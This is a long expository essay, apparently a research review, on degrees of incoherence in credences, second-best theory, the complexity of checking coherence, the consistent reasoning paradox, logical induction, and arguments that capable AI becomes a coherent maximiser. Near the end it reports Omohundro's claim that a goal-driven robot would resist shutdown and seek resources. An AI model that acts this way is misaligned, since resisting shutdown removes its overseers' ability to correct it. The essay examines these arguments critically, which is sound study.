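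We can conclude that the less incoherent of any two sets is in some way better only if we also accept the principle that it is better to miss out on a smaller amount of guaranteed accuracy. If one investor turns down a fund that would certainly have paid $90 more than the one they chose, and another turns down a fund that would certainly have paid $1 more, the first seems to have made the worse decision, although they may still end up richer. This intuition supports the principle, but nobody has a conclusive argument for the principle. Even if it is right, someone choosing an investor to manage their savings would mainly want to know who usually earns more.

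### Coherence as a guide to action

Staffel measures how well credences guide action by how much money a bettor could extract from the agent. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, objects that less exploitable credences can lead to worse decisions. In Konek's example, Joshua knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads. His credence in heads is 0.2, as it should be, but his credence in tails is also 0.2. A bettor can buy two tickets from him for 20 cents each, one that pays $1 if the coin lands heads and one that pays $1 if it lands tails. The bettor is then sure to make 60 cents on total stakes of $2, or 30 cents per dollar staked.

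The nearest coherent pair is 0.5 and 0.5. If Joshua moves there, he becomes more accurate however the coin lands, and nobody can make a Dutch book against him. But his credence in heads was exactly right, and now it is wrong. Suppose he must choose between two options:

- Option F pays 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails.
- Option G loses 1 if the coin lands heads and pays 6 if it lands tails.

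With a credence of 0.2 in heads, Joshua calculates expected payoffs of 3.8 for F and 4.6 for G, and correctly chooses G. After the move, with a credence of 0.5, he gets 3.5 for F and 2.5 for G, and chooses F. If he had used his credence in tails instead, he would have chosen F both before and after the move, because G looks better only when that credence is above 2/3. So after the move, neither credence leads him to the correct choice.

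Joshua would do better to raise his credence in tails towards 0.8 and leave heads alone. If he moves halfway there, to 0.2 in heads and 0.5 in tails, his expected squared error is 0.41. If he instead moves halfway to the nearest coherent pair, to 0.35 in each, it is 0.545. In both cases, a bettor can extract 15 cents per dollar from him.

Staffel replies that her theory is meant for evaluating credences, not for advising people how to change them. She thinks moving straight to the nearest coherent credences is a reasonable default for someone with no other information, but Joshua knows the coin's chances. Jackson finds her restriction to evaluation disappointing, since imperfect thinkers could use advice about how to reason.

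Konek keeps Staffel's strategy but replaces exploitability with a better measure of practical value. This measure averages how far the option recommended by the agent's credences falls short of the best one, across every choice between two options that the agent might face. On this measure too, for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that do better in every possible world. If the agent's measures of accuracy and practical value are similar enough, some small step towards coherence is sure to improve both. Konek proves this for a proposition and its negation, but does not fully defend the assumption that the measures must be similar. For some pairs of standard measures, an agent with credences of 0.9 and 0.2 has no step that is sure to improve both.

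People who use language models may also have information that makes the straight path a poor choice. For example, someone who knows that Claude Haiku's direct answers are usually better than the ones implied by its other answers has a reason to stay near the direct answer instead of taking the midpoint between the two.

### When new evidence reverses the ranking

In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic argues that luck can determine which of two agents is more coherent. Agents A and B have opinions about θ, a coin's chance of landing tails. A curve represents each agent's opinions, and the area under any stretch of it is the agent's credence that θ lies in that range. The total area under a coherent agent's curve is 1. B is closer to coherence than A because the area under B's curve, 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), is π, while the area under A's curve, 1/(1 − θ), is infinite.

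A and B toss the coin once and multiply their curves by the probability of the result at each θ. After tails, A's curve is θ/(1 − θ), which still has infinite area, while B's area falls to π/2. After heads, they multiply by 1 − θ. A's curve becomes a flat line at 1, with an area of 1, and B's area is again π/2. Only A is now perfectly coherent, although both updated in the same way.

One objection is that A and B skip a step in Bayes' rule, dividing by the overall probability of the evidence. Without this step, even a coherent agent becomes incoherent. For example, a flat curve at 1 has an area of only 1/2 after one toss. Babic replies that rescaling every curve to an area of 1 would erase the incoherence that the measure is supposed to track. All that would matter is whether an agent's curve can be rescaled, which is not a matter of degree. Babic also points out that statisticians often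 use priors with infinite area.

The reversal can also happen without infinite areas or a missing division. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.8 or 0.4, and Cora and Dev each have a credence of 0.5 in both possibilities. Their credences in heads and tails should therefore be 0.6 and 0.4. Cora's are 0.6 and 0.5, and Dev's are 0.63 and 0.42, so Dev is closer to coherence. After the toss, each applies Bayes' rule, dividing by their own credence in the result. If the coin lands heads, Cora's credences in the two possibilities add up to 0.6/0.6 = 1, and Dev's to 0.6/0.63, or about 0.95. Cora is now closer to coherence, because her only mistake was in her credence in tails, which she doesn't use in this case. If the coin lands tails, Cora's credences add up to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and Dev's again to about 0.95, so Dev is still closer.

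A defender of approximate coherence can accept these reversals by saying that the measure describes an agent's credences only at one moment. Babic replies that an agent's current credences already include commitments about what to believe after heads and after tails, so the problem arises even at a single moment. Either way, if one language model is more coherent than another before reading a document, it may not be afterwards.

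### Accurate methods that produce contradictions

De Bona and Staffel's theorem is about improving credences an agent already has. An agent also has to choose a method for forming judgements. Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that when time and computing power are limited, more accurate methods are often less coherent.

One simple way to choose a car is to buy the cheapest and look at safety only if prices are equal. This method never produces a cycle, but it would choose a dangerous car to save a few dollars. A better method ignores price differences under $1,000 and then compares safety. Suppose a shopper uses it on these three cars:

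| Car | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| C | $17,800 | 1 star |

The shopper chooses A over B and B over C because the prices are close and the first car in each pair is safer. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so the shopper chooses C over A, which completes a cycle. They could avoid the cycle by always choosing the cheapest car, but they would usually make worse purchases.

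Thorstad says this tradeoff is common but not universal. A shopper with unlimited time could weigh every feature of every car and make decisions that are both good and consistent. Cycles may still be harmful, but the example shows that removing them by simplifying the method can do more harm than leaving them in.

### The theory of the second best

Economists met a similar problem in the 1950s. In the standard model of a perfectly competitive economy, the price of every good equals its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Many economists assumed that if some prices could not be made to equal marginal cost, governments should still make as many of the others equal it as they could. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that this can be a mistake. The encyclopedia article *Theory of Second Best* explains that if a monopoly keeps one price above marginal cost, it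 is generally no longer best for the other prices to equal marginal cost.

Suppose a monopolist sells tea far above cost, while coffee sells at cost. Some people who would choose tea if both sold at cost now buy coffee. A tax on coffee would move its price away from marginal cost, but it could make people better off overall by bringing some of them back to tea.

Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, points out that the theorem is about maximisation in general, and suggests formal epistemology as one application. Suppose a goal depends on several quantities, and a constraint, such as a budget, forces trade-offs between them. At the best point, for any two quantities, the rate at which one makes up for a loss of the other equals the rate at which the constraint allows them to be swapped. If something prevents this equality for one pair, it will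 generally fail for other pairs too at the best point still available.

Approximating an ideal is not always a mistake. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, notes that the theorem is about rates of exchange, so the best achievable state may still share some features with the ideal. The theorem also requires the quantities to interact. For example, if one of two rowers on opposite sides of a boat tires, the other should ease off too, or the boat will turn. When the quantities don't interact, the original rules can remain correct, as Laroque and Gauthier show for several economic problems in *Separability and public finance*. Schwarz adds that if each quantity is good in itself, contributes separately to the total and is always better in larger amounts, the achievable state closest to the ideal is plausibly the best one.

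Satisfying more norms of rationality is probably not always an improvement for an agent. If we value coherence because it brings accuracy and good decisions, then satisfying one more norm is not an improvement when it makes the agent less accurate and its decisions worse.

Joshua DiPaolo has applied the idea of the second best to belief. Schwarz, in *DiPaolo on second best epistemology*, illustrates it with a restaurant bill. An ideal reasoner never makes mistakes in arithmetic, so they would waste their time by checking the total. People do make mistakes, so they should sometimes check. DiPaolo holds that being prone to error is enough for different norms to apply to an agent. Schwarz doubts this, because someone who errs only because they don't try should arguably just try.

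A similar problem arises with the axiom that requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth. Jackson describes two students who consider a logical truth that neither can prove. One gives it a credence of 0.5, and the other gives it 1. The second student satisfies the axiom in this case, but most people would say the first is more reasonable. Someone who is certain of claims without a proof will also be certain of some that are false.

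### Repairing one inconsistency at a time

Finding the nearest coherent credences for many related questions at once can take an enormous amount of computation, so one might instead fix contradictions as they turn up. In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, the economist Lipsey (2012) warns that meeting one condition of the ideal in one market does not guarantee an improvement. Policymakers need specific knowledge of that market and its links to others.

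Piecemeal repairs to credences can fail for the same reason. Suppose a model gives a 0.8 chance of rain in answer to one question, 0.6 in answer to a reworded version, and a 0.4 chance of no rain in answer to each of two further wordings. The last three answers agree, and only the first conflicts with them. A user notices that the first two disagree and raises the second to 0.8. Those two now match, but the number of contradictory pairs rises from three to four, and the squared distance to coherence from 0.03 to 0.04. If it stays dry, the total squared error will be 2.00 instead of 1.72.

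The user could have changed both answers to 0.7 instead. This reduces the squared distance to 0.01 and the total squared error by 0.02, whether or not it rains. The same method works for any single condition that only adds credences or sets them equal. The smallest change that satisfies the condition, measured by the sum of the squared changes, always reduces the total squared error by exactly that sum. This follows from Pythagoras's theorem, because every possible world also satisfies the condition. These repairs therefore avoid the problem of the second best. The argument does not cover conditions that multiply credences, such as the rule for conditional probability.

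The guaranteed gain is also small. In this example, the error falls from 0.52 to 0.50 if it rains and from 1.72 to 1.70 if it does not. This may partly explain why Paleka and colleagues' forecaster did not reliably become more accurate when it adjusted its answers to satisfy chosen checks.

Jackson reports that when an agent has to satisfy several norms, Staffel leans towards measuring the distance to the nearest credences that satisfy all of them together, instead of scoring each norm separately. This helps with Joshua's coin because if credences must be coherent and also match known chances, the only acceptable pair is 0.2 and 0.8, so he has no reason to move towards 0.5 and 0.5.

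Preferences can be harder to repair, because there may be no middle value to move to. Gustafsson's coffee drinker could remove the cycle by reversing any one of their three preferences. But only the preference for three lumps of sugar over one rests on a difference they can taste. If they reverse that one, their ranking will be transitive but will put the cup they like least at the top.

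## Could consistent rationality be guaranteed, even in principle?

Repairing contradictions one at a time may leave others behind, so a guarantee of coherence has to cover all of an agent's credences together. That was easy in Andrews and Sarkar's test of stock forecasts, where the linear program had only four outcomes. Most sets of claims allow far more. If n claims are logically independent, any combination of them can be true, so there are 2ⁿ possible worlds. Ten claims give 1,024 worlds, 30 give over a billion, and 300 give more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

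A clever method might not need to check the worlds one by one. Most computer scientists doubt that any such method is fast on every set of claims, although nobody has proved them right.

### Why checking for coherence is hard

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists treat such algorithms as efficient. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that an efficient algorithm can check. One example is whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. A map coloured this way proves that the answer is "yes", and anyone can check it by comparing the colours of neighbouring countries.

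A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP translates efficiently into it. (A problem that meets the second condition is NP-hard, whether or not it is in NP.) An efficient algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore solve them all. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and whether one exists is the P versus NP question. It was still open on 3 December 2026, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

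Deciding whether credences over logically connected claims are coherent is NP-complete. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) traces the problem to George Boole in 1854 and the proof to Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou in 1988. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) gives a short version of the argument. The problem is in NP because coherent credences always have a short proof. For 30 credences, the proof is a list of at most 31 worlds and their probabilities, which can be checked with simple arithmetic. The problem is also NP-hard, because a forecaster who gives credence 1 to every claim is coherent only if all the claims can be true together. Deciding whether they can is the satisfiability problem, or SAT, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

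According to *On the Complexity of the Numerically Definite Syllogistic and Related Fragments*, checking coherence remains NP-hard even when each claim links at most two basic statements. Checking whether such claims can all be true together is easy without probabilities, so the probabilities add difficulty.

An efficient test of coherence would also be an efficient test of whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match, which is an NP-complete problem. Suppose someone is about to colour a map in red, green and blue. A forecaster gives each country a 1/3 chance of being each colour, and gives no chance to a country having two colours or to two neighbours having the same colour. Each country's three chances add up to 1, so in every world with a positive probability, each country has exactly one colour and differs from its neighbours. The forecaster can therefore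 be coherent only if three colours are enough for the map. If they are enough, the forecaster is coherent, because taking a valid colouring and swapping its colours at random gives each country a 1/3 chance of each.

Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg all border one another, so three colours are not enough to colour them without two neighbours matching. At most one of the four can be red, but the probabilities of red that the forecaster assigns to them add up to 4/3.

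### Checks on a few claims at a time

Checking small groups of claims takes much less computation than checking all the claims together. A thousand claims contain about 166 million groups of three, and each group has at most eight possible worlds. A computer can check all of these, whereas the number of possible worlds for all thousand claims has 302 digits. Dragonevskiy points out that for any fixed group size, the work grows only polynomially with the number of claims. Checking larger groups can reveal more contradictions, but only checking all the claims together is certain to reveal every one.

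Small checks can miss contradictions that appear only when many claims are taken together. For example, suppose a country is surrounded by a ring of 101 others, each of which borders the central country and its two neighbours in the ring. With only three colours, the ring has to alternate between the two colours not used for the centre, which is impossible because the ring has an odd number of countries. But if we remove any one country, three colours are enough for the rest. Each of the forecaster's claims mentions at most two countries, so any group of 50 claims leaves out at least one of the 102. A check on every group of up to 50 claims would therefore find nothing wrong.

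A person looking at this map will see the problem in seconds. Other large maps have no such obvious pattern, and unless P equals NP, no efficient method can find the contradiction in all of them.

### Coherence by construction

A system might avoid having to check its credences for coherence by using ones that are coherent from the start. The easiest way is to pick one possible world and give credence 1 to everything true in it and 0 to everything false. These credences are coherent but almost certainly wrong. Coherence alone therefore takes little computation, even though checking arbitrary credences for it is NP-complete. The hard part is finding coherent credences that also fit the evidence.

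A Bayesian network is a more useful construction. It is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others, with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct influences. With 30 yes-or-no variables and at most three direct influences on each, the tables need no more than 240 numbers. These numbers determine a probability for each of the billion or so possible worlds, so all the probabilities that follow from the network are coherent. But those probabilities can be hard to calculate. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating them exactly is NP-hard.

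Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating the right probability is NP-hard, though an approximate answer would be good enough for most purposes. Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* states that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can take any network and any piece of evidence and always get within ε of the right probability, for any ε below 1/2. So no efficient algorithm can guarantee a smaller error than always answering 50%, which is never wrong by more than 1/2. The result holds even with a single piece of evidence and at most three direct influences on each variable.

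A lock with 30 switches shows how this can happen. Someone sets each switch at random, and we hear a click. The lock always clicks if the setting opens it, and any other setting has a one in 10¹⁸ chance of causing an accidental click. We have the full plans of the lock and want to know how likely it is that the lock opened.

If even one setting opens the lock, the chance of hitting it was about one in a billion, a billion times the chance of an accident, so the lock has almost certainly opened. If no setting opens it, the probability that it opened is exactly zero. We could therefore use any estimate guaranteed to be within 0.49 of the true probability to determine whether some setting opens the lock. When the lock's plans can be any logical formula, this is the satisfiability problem.

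### Which cases are easy

Many cognitive scientists model human thought as Bayesian inference. Critics object that this would take too much computation, and some of these scientists reply that the brain only approximates it. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011), Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij objected to this reply. Their example is finding the most probable explanation, which is the combination of hypotheses that is most likely given some observations. This is NP-hard, and so is finding a combination that is nearly as probable, or even one whose probability is above some fixed level, however low.

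Researchers who use approximate algorithms often find that they run fast and give good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that these algorithms do well only on some kinds of input, and that such inputs have special features that make the problem easy. Restricting the inputs removes the difficulty, and approximation without such a restriction does not. Kwisthout surveys several restrictions that work:

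- No evidence. A computer can simulate the network many times and count how often an event occurs. Ten thousand simulations usually give a probability to within a percentage point, however many variables there are.
- Evidence that is not too rare. The computer can discard the simulations that contradict the evidence. If the evidence appears in one run out of 100, a million runs leave 10,000 to count. For the lock, it might take a billion runs to hear one click.
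- A network shaped almost like a tree. In a tree, an algorithm can work out exact answers branch by branch. A quantity called treewidth measures how far a network is from a tree. The running time grows exponentially with the treewidth but, as *Fixed-parameter tractable inference for discrete probabilistic programs, via string diagram algebraisation* (2026) notes, only polynomially with the size of the network when the treewidth is limited.
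- No extreme probabilities and few pieces of evidence. The hardness result applies to networks with conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0, as Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, explain. When the influences on a variable can change its probabilities only by a limited factor, sampling is efficient again.

These restrictions depend on the question as well as the network. Simulation can estimate the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to within a percentage point, but the estimate will almost always be zero. Estimating such a probability to within a factor of two is NP-hard, even with no evidence to condition on, because it requires distinguishing a tiny probability from zero.

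It may also be impossible to tell in advance whether a problem is easy. Programs that solve satisfiability problems accept every formula but finish in reasonable time only on some. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) takes the same approach to probabilities, and acknowledges that users of its method will not know beforehand how much computation a problem needs.

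### What the refuted hypothesis changes

Claims about how long NP-complete problems take often rest on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each condition mentions at most three variables. The hypothesis said that for some constant c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof by one of its models that this is false. The model's algorithm needs roughly

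2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps. The exponent still grows with n, but more slowly than cn for any fixed c, so on large enough formulas the algorithm beats every bound of the form 2^(cn). It is still much slower than polynomial.

The results about coherence and approximate inference still hold, because they assume only that P ≠ NP. Claims that these problems require exponential time have lost their support. For example, *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) argued that an algorithm that has to accept any probability tables and any evidence can be efficient only on networks of small treewidth. The proof assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The conclusion now needs another proof, though it could still be true, since a false hypothesis can have true consequences, as Computational Complexity's *The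 Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out.

The new algorithm also counts the solutions of a formula. If every variable is a fair coin toss, this count divided by 2ⁿ is the probability that the formula is true, so the algorithm can also calculate that probability for formulas with short conditions. It is less useful for checking coherence. The most direct way to write a coherence check as a satisfiability problem is to ask for the short list of worlds that proves coherence. For 30 claims, this list has up to 31 worlds with 30 truth values each, which takes up to 930 variables, plus more for the arithmetic. A faster algorithm for 930 variables may still be slower than going through the worlds for 30 claims. Computational Complexity describes the same obstacle for the travelling salesman problem, where the translation into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the new algorithm brings no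 improvement.

The algorithm will make no noticeable difference in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's own settings that the best version of the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer's memory could hold. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version will ever beat the satisfiability programs people already use.

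### The Consistent Reasoning Paradox

All these obstacles concern time, and a computer with enough time could overcome them. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) describes an obstacle that remains even with unlimited time and memory.

They call a reasoner consistent if it always gives an answer and, whenever it answers one wording of a question correctly, it also answers every equivalent wording correctly. This is a stronger requirement than giving the same answer to every wording. They prove that, for some collections of simple optimisation problems, there is a program that answers every problem correctly when each comes in only one wording, but every program that always answers will be wrong infinitely often when the same problems come in every possible wording.

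In one example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments in the shortest possible time. The first treatment delivers *a* per second and the second delivers 1/2 per second. If *a* is above 1/2, the patient should have only the first treatment. If *a* is below 1/2, they should have only the second, for two seconds. If *a* is exactly 1/2, any split is equally good. An answer counts as correct if it is within 0.1 of a best one.

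The same question can have different wordings because it describes the number a with a computer program that prints approximations to a, to any requested precision. Infinitely many programs describe the number 1/2. One might print 0.5 every time, and another might print 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.

A solver can request more and more precise approximations of a until they show that it is above or below 1/2. This works unless a is exactly 1/2, in which case the solver will run forever. If only one wording of that problem can come up, a programmer can store its answer in advance and the solver will be right every time, but no finite list covers all possible wordings. A solver that always answers has to stop requesting approximations at some point and give an answer.

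A hostile questioner can exploit this by writing a program for a that contains a copy of the solver. The program runs the copy on this same question and prints 0.5 until the copy answers. It then chooses later digits that put a just below 1/2 if the answer relied mainly on the first treatment, and just above 1/2 otherwise. The change is small enough to fit all the approximations already printed. The solver's answer is therefore wrong, and running the solver for longer wouldn't have helped, because the program would have kept printing 0.5 until the copy finished.

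This is a simplified version of the argument, but the questions that Bastounis and colleagues construct also contain the code of the system that answers them wrongly. Each question is therefore about as long as the system's program, plus at most 3,300 characters if the language is MATLAB. The system must also make infinitely many errors. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could store the right answers to those questions and obtain a solver that is never wrong, which the argument rules out.

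The solver can avoid ever being wrong if it is allowed to say "I don't know". It gets a time limit and answers only if the approximations have shown by then that a differs from 1/2. A longer limit lets it answer more questions, and every question except the exact tie can be answered with a long enough limit. But no single limit is long enough for all of them, since a may differ from 1/2 only in its millionth digit or its billionth. Bastounis and colleagues prove that a trustworthy system of this kind needs some such rule for giving up.

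### How far the paradox reaches

No real computer has unlimited memory, and a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The model therefore has finitely many possible inputs, and in principle a table could hold a correct answer to each. The theorem does not rule out such a table, although it would be too large for anyone to build.

Bastounis and colleagues reply that a system with human-level intelligence can't have a fixed limit on its input, because a person with a scrollbar could find the last digit of a string of any length, and a machine that imitates people must be able to do the same. They add that there is always a question that defeats the machine and takes hardly more storage than the machine itself. For a model with 100 billion one-byte weights, however, that guarantee allows a question of about 100 billion characters, as many as in 100,000 long novels. They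 answer that the question only has to include the machine's code for basic arithmetic, and that this is usually a tiny part of its code. That is plausible for a system that passes its sums to a small calculator program, but less so for a neural network that does arithmetic with the same weights it uses for everything else.

The errors in the treatment example are also harmless. The solver fails only when the two treatments are almost equally fast, so the wrong choice takes only a tiny fraction of a second longer. This still counts as a failure under the theorem, because its criterion is which treatment is recommended, not how long the treatment takes. Such an error would matter more where a small difference has large consequences, such as at a legal threshold.

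Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no checker, even one that uses randomness, can judge for every question, with a probability above 1/2, whether the system was right. They conclude that an artificial general intelligence cannot be "almost sure", but this wording suggests more than they proved. Every checker will fail on some questions, but one could still be right about 99.9% of the questions that people actually ask.

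They illustrate the paradox with ChatGPT and Gemini, which in 2024 solved one optimisation problem of this kind and got another wrong. Those were ordinary mistakes on short questions, and a better model could avoid them. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that developers should reward models for admitting ignorance. It cites the theorem but does not apply it directly to language models, because the paper does not claim that current models reason consistently in the required sense.

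A system that says "I don't know" to avoid errors leaves some problems unsolved. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves that if a system is accurate and people trust it to be accurate, there are problems that people can solve and the system can't. The proof uses programs that refer to the system itself, similar to Kurt Gödel's theorem about statements that a formal system can't prove. Adding new axioms to the system doesn't help, because the same construction works against the extended system.

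### Logical induction

So far the standard has been having no contradictions at all, however hard they are to find. But a bettor has limited computing power too, and can't profit from a contradiction without finding it. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues used this idea to build a theory called logical induction, which deals with credences in mathematical statements, including ones nobody has yet proved or refuted.

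A logical inductor is a hypothetical market that no efficient trader exploits. The market sets new prices every day for tickets on mathematical statements. A ticket pays $1 if its statement is true, and a theorem prover announces more theorems each day. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell at the day's prices. A trader is efficient if the time it takes on day n grows only polynomially with n. It exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit.

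Suppose the market always prices a statement and its negation at 60 cents each, like the rain tickets in the first example of a Dutch book. A trader can sell one of each every day and gain 20 cents a day forever. A logical inductor can't allow this. But suppose the two prices together exceed $1 by 20 cents on the first day, 10 cents on the second, 5 cents on the third, and so on. The trader's total gain never exceeds 40 cents, which the definition permits. So a logical inductor's prices may be inconsistent on any given day, but the inconsistencies that efficient traders can find have to shrink toward zero.

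Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. Each day the algorithm considers a longer list of possible traders, caps what each can lose, and works out their combined trades at any given set of prices. It then chooses prices at which those trades can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

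Over time, the prices converge to coherent probabilities. If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, the market comes to price them near $1 about as fast as the program lists them, even when their proofs take much longer to find. The theory also gives a sensible answer to Savage's question about a remote digit of π. As long as no efficient trader can find a pattern in the digits, the market will price tickets on "this digit is a 7" at about 10 cents, although the probability axioms require a price of either $0 or $1.

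These guarantees all concern the long run. If someone replaces a logical inductor's prices with nonsense for the first trillion days, it remains a logical inductor, because a trader's gains over those days are finite. So no test over a limited period could show whether a system meets the standard. The algorithm is also far too slow to use.

A language model with fixed weights fails even this lenient standard if it contradicts itself in a way that a trader can find, because it doesn't learn from its losses and the trader can make the same profit every day. Dragonevskiy adapts the idea to a single moment by limiting traders to bets on a few claims at a time. This makes the standard possible to check, but it allows contradictions that span more claims, like the one in the ring of countries.

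### What worst-case theorems imply about ordinary use

Computational complexity doesn't explain most of the failures researchers have measured in language models. The stock forecasts involved four possible outcomes. DeepSeek's answer about the batteries needed two multiplications and an addition, and a model that gives an event and its negation probabilities of 35% and 88% could detect the inconsistency by adding the two numbers. These tasks are all far too small for NP-hardness to matter.

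A worst-case theorem shows that every method of a certain kind fails on some inputs, but not how many. Those inputs might include most of the questions people ask, or none of them. For example, people routinely use satisfiability programs on problems that would be impractical to solve if every formula were as hard as the hardest. Similarly, an assistant's failures on questions that contain its own code don't affect a user who asks about tomorrow's weather.

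The rarity of failures is less reassuring when somebody is looking for them. KataGo almost never met ring positions in games against itself, but its opponents learned to create them. A proof that such weaknesses always exist means that a developer who has fixed all the known ones still can't promise that there are no others.

The theorems still allow narrower guarantees. A hospital could build a diagnostic system on a tree-like network with a fixed set of symptoms and diseases, and every probability it gave would be coherent and correct according to the network. The developer of a general assistant can't guarantee this for every network a user might describe. Unless P equals NP, an assistant that always answers in polynomial time will sometimes be wrong by at least 49 percentage points.

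## Do systems become more consistent as they become more capable?

Even if no assistant can be coherent on every question, assistants might contradict themselves less often as they become more capable. Some researchers argue that this is inevitable, because inconsistency makes a system perform worse and a capable system will remove whatever makes it perform worse. Their argument matters for AI safety, since many predictions about dangerous AI assume a system that consistently pursues one goal.

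### The argument from exploitation

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented an early version of this argument at a conference in 2008. The published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), describes an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This agent will travel in circles, using up time and energy without ending up anywhere better, and other agents can take its money as it does so. According to Omohundro, any agent that does not act as if it maximises expected utility can suffer such losses.

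*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, shows that inconsistency can be costly even when nobody exploits it. A hospital administrator wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, and a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If the administrator pays for the transplant and refuses the machine, swapping the two would save two more lives and leave $900,000 to spend. An administrator who leaves no such improvement unmade will act as if every life had the same price. (The exceptions are options too large for the money that remains.)

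Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about risk. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that there is only a 50% chance of playing, so these preferences violate the independence axiom.

To exploit them, a trader sets a switch to "A", for the certain million, and announces a coin toss. The player gets whatever the switch is set to if the coin lands tails, and nothing if it lands heads. Before the toss, the player pays a penny to move the switch to "B", for the gamble on $5 million. If the coin lands tails, they now prefer the certain million and pay another penny to move the switch back, which leaves them two pennies worse off than if they had never touched it. A player who foresees the second payment can avoid both by refusing the first,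 but the coffee drinker in the earlier money pump had the same escape, and Gustafsson blocked it by asking for payment at the start.

The full argument has three steps:

1. An agent that does not act as if it maximises expected utility will sometimes choose something worse, by its own preferences, than another option it had.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not make such choices.
3. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will therefore act as if they maximise expected utility.

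Many writers then add that a system like this would be dangerous with almost any goal. Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It can't win while switched off, so it will resist being switched off. It will also try to acquire resources, because they would help it win more.

### Does avoiding losses require a utility function?

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, rejects the first step. He found that none of the theorems people cite for it states it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Leonard Savage describe which preferences fit expected utility, but they do not mention losses. The Dutch book theorems do, but they restrict an agent's credences, not its preferences.

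In his essay, Yudkowsky says the real argument is a different theorem, Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. It concerns policies, which specify how an agent will respond to each thing it might observe. Roughly, a policy maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities if no other policy does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some. Thornley replies that the theorem assumes the agent's preferences are transitive and complete, where completeness means that the agent can compare any two options.

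Money pumps are arguments for such axioms, but they rely on assumptions of their own. Thornley focuses on completeness. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album might prefer neither. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg, but many people would still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap cannot have a single utility function, because the album's utility would have to equal both the egg's utility and the higher utility of the egg with a dollar.

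Someone with this gap could lose a dollar by swapping the egg and a dollar for the album, and then swapping the album for the egg alone. But their preferences do not force them to make either swap, and they can avoid the loss by never choosing anything they consider worse than an option they have already turned down. They would then keep the album when offered the egg alone, because they had already given up the egg and a dollar. This rule does not require them to act against their preferences, since they never preferred the egg to the album.

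Thornley proves that an agent following the rule never has to act against its preferences, assuming that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one. So an agent can avoid every money pump for completeness without maximising expected utility. Thornley adds that the money pumps for the other axioms in *Money-Pump Arguments* assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent with incomplete preferences.

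The objection is strong against the claim that an advanced system must have a utility function, but it does not justify every kind of inconsistency. The coffee drinker strictly prefers one cup to the other in every pair, so their preferences have no gaps, and their cycle still costs them money. Thornley's agent also remembers what it has turned down and takes that into account, which a language model cannot do across separate conversations.

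### Which inconsistencies would disappear?

The second step of the argument depends on some process that removes wasteful choices. Omohundro first considers competition. Businesses have an incentive to find and profit from their rivals' irrationalities, and competing species do the same in evolution. But Omohundro points out that these pressures act only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting.

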